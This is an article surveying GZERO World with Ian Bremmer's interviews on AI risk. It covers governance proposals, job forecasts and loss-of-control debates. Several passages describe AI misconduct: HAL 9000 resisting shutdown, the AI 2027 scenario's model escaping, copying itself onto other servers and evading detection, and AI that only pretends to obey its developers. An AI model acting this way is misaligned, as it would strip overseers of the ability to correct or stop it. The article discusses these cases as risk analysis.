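# GZERO World with Ian Bremmer: its interviews and episodes on AI risk

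## The programme and its first AI episodes, 2018 to 2021

GZERO World with Ian Bremmer is a weekly interview programme about international politics on US public television. Its host, Bremmer, is an American political scientist who founded and leads Eurasia Group, a political risk research and consulting firm. The New York public station THIRTEEN presents the programme, and episodes run just under 27 minutes. The programme has covered artificial intelligence since 2018.

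"GZERO" is Bremmer's word for a world in which no country or group of countries leads. GZERO Media, the company that makes the programme, contrasts this world with earlier decades, when the G7 and G20 looked for joint solutions and the United States backed the norms of trade, finance and security. Bremmer brings this concern to AI, where he tends to ask who will make the rules and which governments and companies will gain.

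### Format, ownership and funding

In most episodes, Bremmer explains the week's subject in a scripted opening monologue, interviews one guest at length, and hands over to *Puppet Regime*, a satire with puppets of politicians and executives. A podcast edition has longer cuts of the interviews, and some of Bremmer's sharper questions about AI appear only there.

The programme began on Facebook's video service, Facebook Watch. Its first public television episode, *Welcome to the GZERO* (2018), aired on 14 July 2018 with Senator Rand Paul as the guest. Stations nationwide could carry the programme from 5 October, according to Eurasia Group's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer to air nationwide on public television* (2018). Eurasia Group set up GZERO Media as a subsidiary in 2017, and Bremmer is president of both companies and an executive producer of the programme.

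First Republic Bank was the founding funder, and its advertisements appear in all the early AI episodes. By July 2025 the lead sponsor was the warehouse owner Prologis. WNET Group (2025), THIRTEEN's parent, listed the other funders as Cox Enterprises, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Susan S. and Kenneth L. Wallach Foundation, and the individual donors Koo and Patricia Yuen.

GZERO Media also publishes several series that viewers can easily confuse with the programme. *Quick Take* and *ask ian* are short commentaries by Bremmer, and GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer returns for Season 9* lists them as separate series. Microsoft is GZERO Media's partner in *Global Stage*, a series of discussions at events such as Davos and the UN General Assembly. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, has been a guest on the television programme.

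### Four terms

Four terms from the debate about AI risk come up throughout the programme's later episodes. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do every cognitive task a human professional can. *Superintelligence* is AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task. *Alignment* is the technical problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

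Misalignment and loss of control are separate ideas. A badly aligned system may do little harm if its operators can switch it off, and operators may lose control of a system that nobody meant to be dangerous. Guests in the early episodes rarely use this vocabulary, and sometimes mean something else when they do.

### A contest between states

The programme's early AI episode "Ok, Google: Give Me the World" dates from 2018, when the programme was on Facebook Watch. GZERO Media's online introduction to the episode opens with Vladimir Putin's remark to students the previous autumn that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". According to the introduction, Putin probably knew he would not be that leader, because the contest was between the United States and China. The introduction calls this contest "this generation's Space Race" and says either side might win.

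The interview is less warlike than the way it was presented. In GZERO Media's *Ok, Google*, the podcast edition, Bremmer interviewed Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud and director of Stanford University's AI laboratory. China comes up only in the second half, when Bremmer asked whether the Chinese government's plan for AI up to 2030 had surprised her. Li, who grew up in China, was impressed but not surprised. She thought China had room to grow in basic research and was strongest where a product already had a great many users, as with WeChat and Alibaba. Bremmer said this was because China had more people and more data, and she agreed.

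They spent longer on who should guide the technology's development. Li argued for "human-centered AI", meaning systems that extend what people can do instead of replacing them. Bremmer doubted that the companies in charge would build it, citing their duty to shareholders, their interest in short-term profit and their male-dominated culture. Li replied that technology reflects a society's collective values, and that her colleagues at Stanford and Google were working on fairness, education and health care. This did not really answer Bremmer's point about corporate incentives, since she was describing the good intentions of people she knew. She was more direct about diversity, saying that a field with so much influence needed far more diverse people in it.

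Li then asked Bremmer whether the world had been ready for nuclear technology. He said it clearly had not, but that Robert Oppenheimer could at least tell himself he was helping to defeat the Nazis. Now, Bremmer said, private companies were making the breakthroughs, while political systems were fragmented and Washington was doing little to lead. He asked whether the companies should still go as fast as humanly possible. Li said that no technology should advance that way "without thinking and without care". She did not say who would slow it down, and Bremmer moved on to China.

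### Companies, data and jobs

GZERO World turned to the companies building AI in *Big Brother is Watching You (And You. And You. And You, Too)*, broadcast on 7 June 2019. The guest was Amy Webb, a futurist at New York University, whose book *The Big Nine* argues that six American companies and three Chinese ones (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent) are building the future of AI. Webb said in the episode that she left out Huawei because it makes components, while the nine hold most of the patents, attract the best researchers and own the software frameworks and custom chips.

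Webb worried about a gradual loss of choice. Her first example was her husband answering a text message with "That's great!", a phrase he never uses, because his phone had offered it as a button. She expected such small nudges to add up as Google, Amazon and Apple merged people's digital, health and education data into one "personal data record". A house might then keep the garage door shut on a mild day because its owner could walk the mile to work. Webb said that no company had this on its product plan, but she had modelled it from the data the companies already held and called it plausible.

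Bremmer pressed Webb hardest on work. She had said that many people would lose their jobs and that no retraining would help them. He asked what share of the workforce she meant, and offered 5, 10 and 50 per cent. She declined to choose, saying that the job titles in US labour statistics are badly out of date, but maintained that the number would be more than existing social structures could handle. Nothing in the interview allows a listener to check that claim.

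Webb proposed paying people a fraction of a penny each time a company used their data, as a different route to a universal basic income. Bremmer objected that this would entrench inequality, because the poor would live with cheap systems that watch them while the rich would pay for privacy. Webb agreed. She also agreed with him that the American situation was very similar to China's social credit system, adding that it was "just not as codified". In a later GZERO Media interview, *Andrew Yang Shows His Work*, Yang, then a presidential candidate, argued that Americans received none of the value of their own data.

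GZERO World's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, broadcast on 8 October 2021, is mainly about jobs. The guest was Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who had run Google's business in China and now headed the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. His book *AI 2041* describes changes that he thought had an 80 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. AI would outperform most people in banking and insurance, cut the time and cost of finding new drugs to a tenth, and drive cars. It would also widen the gap between rich and poor people, companies and countries.

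Lee's rule of thumb was that a job was in danger if its tasks needed no more than five seconds of thought, unless customers wanted a human to do it. He thought elderly care would survive because an old person would not want a robot for a companion.

Bremmer argued that many jobs employers regard as routine, such as driving a taxi or serving in a cheap restaurant, also give customers company. If machines take those jobs while inequality grows, he said, most people will have less human contact. Lee twice replied, "I hope not." He said displaced workers of fifty could not become programmers or brain surgeons, so they would move into personal services, and wealthy people would have more money to spend on those. In the longer cut, GZERO Media's *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, Bremmer asked whether this meant many more people serving a small group of rich people.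 Lee said no, and mentioned coaches and paid companions for the middle class.

The five-second rule has held up poorly. It implies that work needing long thought is fairly safe from automation, and Lee gave programming as an example of such work. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### Weapons, surveillance and the question of control

Bremmer's opening monologue for the Lee episode begins with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which tries to kill its crew when it learns that they want to unplug it. Bremmer plays this for a laugh ("Fair enough, really"). It is an almost textbook case of loss of control, because HAL is protecting a mission, not trying to rule anyone, and treats the people who could stop it as a threat to that mission.

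The dangers he then listed were of a different kind, because in all but perhaps one, the harm comes from people using a tool as they intend. He showed a deepfake (a fabricated video) of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. He cited reports that the Chinese government was training facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority. He also returned to HAL, citing a United Nations report on an autonomous military drone in Libya's civil war as proof that "killer robots" had arrived, though unlike HAL, the drone was doing what someone had sent it to do. GZERO Media (2021) summarised his list as deepfakes, misinformation, autonomous weapons, the surveillance of ethnic minorities and the loss of low-skilled jobs, which is the possible exception.

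When Bremmer asked whether the world needed a Geneva Convention for military AI, Lee answered that autonomous weapons are deadly, cheap, easy to build and easy for terrorists to obtain, and that governments should treat them like chemical or biological weapons. For most other dangers he trusted engineering more than law, noting that circuit breakers had made electricity safer and anti-virus software had made the internet safer.

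Lee also spoke of "misalignment", but he meant a conflict between companies and their users. People want to become happier and better informed, while an internet company wants more of their attention. The software he described does what its owner asks. He suggested that governments audit AI as they audit taxes. Bremmer asked what rule a company could have broken, since nothing like a tax code existed for algorithms. Lee proposed a low bar, such as a ban on knowingly biased systems and on fake news that 99.9 per cent of people would recognise as fake. In the long run he put more faith in subscriptions, which would let a company earn money by serving its users.

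Neither Li nor Lee thought superintelligence worth much worry. In his last question to Li in 2018, Bremmer asked whether she feared that she was opening Pandora's box, since some people warned of the end of humanity. Li compared current algorithms with her 22-month-old child, who could see, handle objects, find her way around, speak and communicate emotion, and concluded that machines were "very, very, very far" from matching her. Speech has since proved much easier for machines than Li implied, while handling objects has come more slowly. Apart from acknowledging that people make mistakes with any technology, Li discussed only how far machines had to go, and neither she nor Bremmer asked what anyone should do if machines caught up.

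Lee had been blunter in April 2019, in *Will Superintelligent Machines Take Over*, a one-minute video in another GZERO Media series, *A. I. in 60 Seconds*. He called rule by machines "very unlikely". He argued that existing AI was pattern recognition under full human control, and that it would take at least ten or twenty huge breakthroughs to make AI as intelligent as a person. These included self-awareness, compassion, the ability to reason and plan, and a desire to rule over humans. He told viewers "don't worry about it" and advised them to attend to security, privacy and inequality instead.

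This argument has two weaknesses. Machines could reason and plan within a few years, and they did not need compassion first. The argument also assumes that a dangerous machine must want power for its own sake, but HAL shows how a machine could resist its operators to carry out an ordinary task.

GZERO World billed its 21 January episode, *Changing the AI Conversation* (2022), with the question of whether people could learn to control AI before it controlled them. In his monologue, Bremmer applied the question mostly to social media and facial recognition. He said it bothered him less that a few technology billionaires had power over digital life than that they no longer fully understood their own algorithms. His guest was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had just published *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

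Schmidt came closer than the earlier guests to the later debate. He expected AI of nearly human intelligence "within a few decades". Bremmer pointed out that specialists had understood nuclear weapons, whereas AI researchers often cannot explain why their systems work. Schmidt agreed that this was new and added that the systems keep learning while in use, so a system might learn something its owners would object to without their knowing. His example, though, was a talking toy that teaches a child a false or prejudiced idea. He then returned to feeds that make people anxious because anxious people keep looking, and admitted that he had been naive about this ten years earlier.

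He also feared that events would move so fast that an adversary would let an AI system "launch on warning", starting a war before any human had discussed it. He proposed bringing historians, economists and social scientists together with the engineers, as American strategists had done in the 1950s when they worked out nuclear deterrence. He claimed that nobody in the West was organising such a discussion. That was too sweeping even then, because the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had been holding conferences on the long-term risks of AI since 2015.

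Schmidt also focused on China. Bremmer suggested that Western governments should make algorithms reflect Western values, as Beijing does with Chinese values. Schmidt called that "too strong a claim", though he wanted democracies to decide what kind of online life they would accept. In the podcast edition, GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, he said it was very important to stay two generations ahead of China in computer chips. Neither man asked whether such a race might make AI less safe.

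Several dangers that now dominate discussion of AI are missing from all four interviews. No one mentioned AI systems that break into computer networks or speed up the building of their own successors. Webb worried about a few companies' hold on personal data, but not about what their owners could do with machines more capable than any human staff. Biology came up only as good news, with Schmidt expecting synthetic biology to become an "immense new business" and describing a company that had shown him concrete it had grown instead of mixed.

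## 2023 and 2024: Mustafa Suleyman's plan for governing AI, and other guests' answers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bremmer proposed rules for AI himself, as well as asking who would make them. He wrote his plan with Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and then ran the start-up Inflection AI. They presented it in August 2023 in GZERO Media's *Governing AI Before It's Too Late*. Evan Solomon, the company's publisher, hosted the conversation, and Bremmer took part as Suleyman's co-author rather than his interviewer.

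Bremmer does not seem to have interviewed Suleyman in a regular television episode of *GZERO World*, although clips from their conversation come with an invitation to watch the programme. The conversation belongs to a separate series, *GZERO Reports*. GZERO Media (2023) also released it on the programme's podcast on 26 August, and at 40 minutes it is too long for a television episode. The two men did appear on public television that month, when the journalist Walter Isaacson interviewed them on *Amanpour and Company*.

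### Why power moves to companies

Mustafa Suleyman's plan comes from a *Foreign Affairs* essay that his website reproduces as *The AI power paradox* (2023). The paradox is that AI creates new problems for governments and, by improving so fast, makes those problems harder to solve.

The essay argues that outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where. These companies guard their computing power and algorithms, so only they understand most of what they are building. The European Union needed a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies, and AI is developing much faster. Governments will not simply stop the work, either. The US and Chinese governments each fear the other getting ahead more than they fear the technology, so they see a pause as unilateral disarmament.

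The essay also rejects nuclear arms control as a template, because AI is far easier to copy or steal than a bomb. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked within days of its release in 2023. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size.

Spending figures support the claim about companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

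The essay says little about loss of control and more about misinformation, surveillance, lost jobs and weapons. It predicts that developers will "soon" build self-improving systems, but calls the danger of AI improving and copying itself beyond human control "admittedly speculative".

### The plan

Bremmer and Suleyman modeled *techno-prudential policy* on finance, where macroprudential regulators look for failures that could spread from one bank through the whole financial system and try to prevent them without stopping growth. The policy would treat AI's risks to global stability in the same way. Bremmer explained the comparison in *The AI power paradox*, a *Quick Take* commentary with the same title as the essay. He argued that the Americans, Chinese and Europeans disagree about much else but work together in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund because none of them can risk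 a financial collapse.

The essay says that AI governance should follow five principles. One is that it should be *precautionary*, because some harms may be irreversible. Rules should prevent such harms in advance, and developers should have to prove that their systems are safe. Bremmer blurred this in his commentary by also urging regulators to be cautious, because their mistakes could cut off innovation. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it's too late* went further and summarised the principle as "rules should do no harm". That wording could be used to argue against regulating a risky new model, even though the essay's principle would restrain the developer.

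Governance should be *agile*, with institutions that can change course as AI changes. It should be *inclusive*, with companies attending summits and signing agreements alongside states, and scientists, trade unions and civil society groups also taking part. To be *impermeable*, it should cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chips to users, because one dangerous model could do damage everywhere. Bremmer described membership as "easy in and very hard out". Finally, governance should be *targeted*, because disinformation needs different tools from AGI. To choose the right tools, regulators need experts and direct access to important models.

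Three institutions would put these principles into practice:

- A scientific body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would establish the facts.
- An arrangement between the United States and China would limit their AI race and the spread of dangerous systems, perhaps by monitoring chips and data centres.
- A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to crises, with authority to take an extremely dangerous open-source model off the internet or tell national authorities to do so. The essay accepts that this means "some level of online censorship".

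### Would it work?

Bremmer and Suleyman write that global governance of AI is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology. If so, a regime fails as soon as one capable state stays out, and they offer no way to make the United States or China join. They write that leaving should have serious consequences but don't specify who would impose them. The comparison with finance is weakest on enforcement, because a bank that defies regulators can lose its licence and its access to dollars, whereas people anywhere can download a model released in a country outside the regime.

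The standard may be stricter than necessary. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of scarce chips, so an agreement among the few countries that make or host those chips could slow the spread of dangerous systems even if it had gaps. It would mostly delay the spread, though, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The argument for including companies in AI governance is that they already make the important decisions, so an agreement without them would leave out the people whose conduct it is meant to change. The essay says states must keep a final veto and guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Bremmer added in his commentary that companies would not get equal votes. In the 2023 PBS interview with Isaacson, *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI*, he was unsure whether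 companies should sign treaties at all.

But the essay also says that governments "neither understand nor control AI". A government in that position would depend on the companies to tell it what to veto. The essay has only one sentence on capture and proposes nothing specific to prevent it. Suleyman also had an interest in the plan, since he ran Inflection, one of the companies that would have gained a seat, though the essay discloses his role there. The arrangement could be a real check on companies if independent auditors had direct access to the models, but otherwise it would mostly confirm the power that companies have.

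Bremmer warned Isaacson of another danger, that governments and technology companies could most easily agree about AI by forgetting the average citizen and using the technology for surveillance and control.

### What came of it

Only the scientific body exists in anything like the proposed form, and Bremmer helped create it. He was a rapporteur of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, as GZERO Media disclosed in *The UN unveils plan for AI* when the advisory body published its final report in September 2024. He also sat on its executive committee, according to *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, by Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, was on the committee too, so the advisory body followed the essay's advice to include companies.

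According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the advisory body looked at seven recent AI governance initiatives and found that only seven of the UN's 193 member states had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. The advisory body's seven recommendations included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, common standards and a fund for countries with few resources.

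The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. The *Foreign Affairs* essay's contribution is harder to judge, because Canada and France had proposed a similar panel in 2018.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China and Russia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The country with the leading AI companies opposed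 even a purely advisory body, which suggests that an impermeable regime would be hard to build.

The panel is also weaker than the one Suleyman had described to Isaacson, which would have had access to all the largest laboratories so that it could test their models and inspect their training data. The UN's panel reviews existing research, and UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that governments need evidence to make good rules for AI but may miss their chance if they wait for conclusive proof (United Nations, 2026). It also found that the companies developing AI carry out many of the safety assessments themselves (UNRIC, *AI explained*). The essay's auditors were supposed to end this dependence on companies.

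The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in May 2024 and agreed on a new dialogue in 2026. But they have no system for inspecting each other's chips or data centres, and no Geotechnology Stability Board exists.

### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, and in November 2025 he took charge of a new team there that aims to build superintelligence. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported his promise of safer, more human-centred models. In 2023 he had stressed that advanced models were becoming more controllable, according to GZERO Media's summary of a clip from the Solomon conversation, but he has since made loss of control much more central to what he says about AI. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which sets out the new team's aims, he wrote that people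 would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to do this.

Suleyman also said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might "run away from us", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. A year later he extended this rule to the whole industry, saying "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

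This goes further than the essay, which explained why governments would reject a pause but never said when a company should stop, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own system is aligned. In September 2026, Suleyman came closer to the essay's idea of outside auditing when he called for the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, which he said would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

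That same month he criticised a rival laboratory, Anthropic, saying that the way it trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to Constantin's *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (2026). He had written in an essay that trying to develop conscious AI would be "catastrophic" for humanity, CBS News reported in *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*.

### Gary Marcus and unreliable models

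Bremmer repeated the essay's view of companies in his monologue for PBS's *Should We Be Worried About AI?* (2023), which aired on 8 September. He said that the United States leads the world's security order, several powers share the economic order, and technology companies will run a coming digital order. His guest, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thought the companies' products were much less capable than they looked.

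Marcus called large language models "auto-complete on steroids". He said they learn which words tend to follow which, but don't understand what the words refer to. One system had produced the false claim that Elon Musk died in a car crash in 2018. It had combined text about people dying in Teslas with text about Musk running Tesla.

Bremmer asked why a chatbot could not check such a claim with a quick search before answering. Marcus said this would mean turning sentences into logic, which researchers had failed to do for 75 years. Bremmer asked again, saying that Google could obviously find the facts. Marcus replied that Google works because a person sorts through the results and makes each decision.

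In the longer cut, GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, Bremmer also asked why GPT-4 did so well on exams if it was no more truthful than its predecessor. Marcus suspected its training data had included similar questions. He cited a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that GPT-4 repeated false stories more readily than the previous version.

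Marcus predicted that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still invent facts if they were only bigger models trained on more data. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and still invented facts, though less often. His forecast is hard to score because GPT-5 was more than a bigger model. Bremmer's idea worked better than Marcus expected, because chatbots now routinely search the web and cite what they find, though they sometimes misread it.

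Marcus was wrong to doubt that such systems would learn deliberate reasoning. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and they have improved a great deal since. He also cited driverless cars as a warning, saying that $100 billion had not produced a reliable one. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

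His proposals do not depend on those forecasts. He wanted every country to have an AI agency or a cabinet-level post, because existing departments could not follow cybercrime, misinformation and everything else in their spare time. He also wanted international coordination, and an approval process modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's for new drugs. Companies could do research freely, but they would have to convince outside scientists that a product was safe before offering it to, say, a hundred million people. He argued that even people who never used such a system needed this protection, because the system would influence other people's political opinions.

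This is more definite than the essay about when a company must prove its case. But it leaves out systems a company uses only internally, and people could lose control of a system before anyone offers it to the public. Congress has created neither the agency nor the approval process.

### What the debate missed

Marcus worried that people would trust AI that did not work well enough. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thought AI could do great harm even if it did not work especially well. Bremmer interviewed her at the Paris Peace Forum in late 2023 for GZERO Media's podcast episode *Talking AI* and asked what worried her most about the debate. She said it focused too much on whether AI would become smarter than people, and too little on what AI would let companies and governments do cheaply and on a large scale.

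Her example was hiring. A company might train a system to choose applicants who resemble its best employees, and correct it carefully for racial and gender bias. The system might still reject everyone prone to depression without the company knowing, because software can infer this from social media posts when a human interviewer cannot. An employer could also deliberately screen out likely union organisers or whistle-blowers. She said that investigating one applicant might once have cost $10,000, which few employers would have paid, but they will use a system that costs ten cents and is right 80 per cent of the time.

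This argument's strength is that it does not depend on a forecast of how capable AI will become. But it does not show that more capable AI is safe, and low cost also helps criminals and terrorists, which was one of the main dangers the essay described.

Bremmer asked whether facial recognition everywhere was becoming inevitable. "Of course not," Tufekci said. She argued that governments ban heavy metals in food, although manufacturers could easily use them, and could ban facial recognition on phones too. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed one such limit by forbidding companies to build facial recognition databases from pictures collected indiscriminately from the internet.

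Tufekci was most encouraged that so many governments were trying to act early. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had told her how hard it is to add guardrails once companies are making money. President Trump revoked one of the measures Tufekci welcomed, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025.

### Davos, 2024

Talk of AI had turned to business by the World Economic Forum in January 2024. Bremmer recorded two interviews there for PBS's *AI Goes to Work* (2024), broadcast on 2 February. In his monologue he said that, according to the International Monetary Fund, AI would negatively affect 40 per cent of all jobs. This overstated the Fund's finding, which was that AI would affect about 40 per cent of jobs. In rich countries the figure was 60 per cent, and the Fund expected roughly half of those jobs to benefit.

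Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist, told Bremmer that AI would not replace people's jobs immediately, because most of the chief executives he had met did not yet know how it was affecting their staff. He also said that AI helps the weakest workers most, though later research on this is more mixed. Grant had come to support testing a universal basic income at about the level of the minimum wage, because he thought work might one day fail to provide food and shelter for everyone. Even people who build AI have kept changing their forecasts about jobs. In June 2026 Suleyman retreated from his prediction about white-collar work and said that AI would take over mundane tasks instead, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*.

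The other guest was Azeem Azhar, a technology writer. He expected closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, to perform better than models anyone can download, but thought people would use thousands of different systems. Both expectations have held up. In the longer cut, GZERO Media's *AI and the future of work*, he worried that a few big companies would control the AI that filters what people see.

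Bremmer observed that the top experts had badly underestimated the speed of progress, and wondered what else they had gotten wrong. Azhar answered that some of them had worried too much about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The subject had dominated the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Azhar was glad to hear "grown-up conversations" at Davos about copyright, regulation and employment.

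Bremmer objected that the experts knew no more about the next five or ten years than they had a year earlier, and asked why they had backed away. Azhar conceded that not all of them had. He guessed that the others had met historians, sociologists and business leaders, "real people who live in the real world", and had seen how many "fantastical assumptions" an AI takeover required. He did not name any of those assumptions or say which was false. Bremmer's first point also counts against Azhar, because if experts had underestimated the speed of progress, people had reason to worry sooner.

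The turn that Azhar welcomed ended in 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo brought the subject back to Bremmer's programme. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, said there was no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

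## 2025: three guests who warn about uncontrolled AI

In 2025 Bremmer interviewed three people on television who think that humans could lose control of AI. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in May; Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, in October; and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, in December. The programme also covered AI as a business. The financial journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin was the guest on *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, broadcast on 14 November.

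### Daniel Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

Bremmer explained AGI in his monologue in GZERO World's *The Race to Superintelligence* (2025), broadcast on 15 May. He said that large language models "aren't yet intelligent" and were skilled but narrow, a view close to Gary Marcus's. He said that ChatGPT, given an apple, will write a recipe in the style of Shakespeare, whereas AGI would know your tastes, order the other ingredients and hire a cook. That example is really about how much a system does without supervision. "Narrow" was already an odd word for a single model that could write code, translate and pass law exams. Language models have since learned to carry out long tasks on their own and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

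Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published a scenario of the near future in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than its staff could alone. China's government responds by merging the country's best AI researchers into one national effort and planning to steal OpenBrain's models. In January 2027, a successor, Agent-2, triples the pace. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. Over the rest of 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything.

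The authors allow for limits to this acceleration. In their example, ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year. A hundredfold speed-up would halve it every 3.65 days, but the gains would stop after five to ten halvings. The model would still become roughly 30 to 1,000 times cheaper to train within weeks or months.

Kokotajlo described the scenario's two endings to Bremmer. In one, the developers never work out how to control systems smarter than themselves, and superintelligent AI that does not care about people ends up running the world, with catastrophic results. This ending does not require the AI to be hostile, unlike Bremmer's own worst case, in which AGI decides to eliminate people to save the planet. In the other ending, the developers succeed and create "a utopia of sorts" in which those who control the AI effectively run society. Scott Alexander, a co-author,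 expected that group to number in the double digits, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that one could fairly call their rule "technofeudalism".

The two endings match the two problems that worried Kokotajlo most. He called it an "open secret" that nobody has a good plan for alignment, and said most alignment researchers did not expect to solve the problem in the next couple of years. A company might therefore own an "army of geniuses" that only pretends to obey. If the army did obey, it would answer to the company's chief executive or perhaps to the president, and he thought neither was acceptable in a democracy. Progress on alignment alone would make the question of who controls the AI more urgent, because an obedient superintelligence is worth far more to its owner.

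Bremmer admitted he was biased because he had found the report "fantastic", and he did not dispute its main claims. His best questions were about motive. He said Exxon's executives in the 1970s could leave the damage to a later generation, but AI executives would face the consequences themselves within a few years. Kokotajlo answered that each of them thinks the world is safest if he wins. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI both started out fearing that someone else would build AGI badly or use it to become a dictator.

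Bremmer then strengthened Kokotajlo's case by saying that the companies would be "right before they're wrong". They would grow richer and more powerful for two or three years, he said, and so would have reason to reject the warning until it was too late. Kokotajlo agreed. He said people usually learn from disasters, as they did when they invented seat belts, but they could not risk learning about superintelligence that way.

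If they are right, we can't infer anything about safety from commercial success. But the argument also makes the forecast harder to disprove, because several years of profitable, harmless AI would be consistent with both the forecast and the opposite view. Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown in current models are a better guide to safety than profits.

As an immediate remedy, Kokotajlo proposed transparency. A company would publish a *model specification* setting out the goals and values it is trying to give its AI, and outsiders could compare this with how the AI behaves. It would also publish a *safety case* explaining why its training should make the AI follow the specification, and academics could challenge the assumptions. The safety case would do more to prevent loss of control, because an AI that was only pretending to share those goals would follow the specification whenever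 anyone checked. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, says that a company cannot check whether its AI has really internalized the specification.

Kokotajlo told Bremmer that transparency was a step towards ending the race between companies. In July 2026 his group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China would agree on and verify, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). He now wanted companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

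### How the forecast has changed

When Bremmer suggested that Kokotajlo was completely convinced AGI was coming soon, Kokotajlo said there was "some doubt". He put the chance at about 80 per cent within five or six years and perhaps 90 per cent within twenty. He said he would now set the scenario's main events in 2028. He and his co-authors had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year, although they thought AGI would probably come later. Alexander described the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the futures they considered possible.

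Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, the date by which he gives it even odds, moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The 80 per cent he had given Bremmer had fallen to roughly 50. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented this as a retreat and quoted Marcus calling the scenario a "work of fiction". In response to similar stories in other newspapers, the AI Futures Project said it had never been confident about 2027.

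Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the first figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speedup of research, which drives the scenario, had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level.

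In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one of Kokotajlo's dates earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In the autumn, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

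The milestones in these forecasts differ, so not all the dates are directly comparable:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Even odds by 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Even odds by December 2030 |
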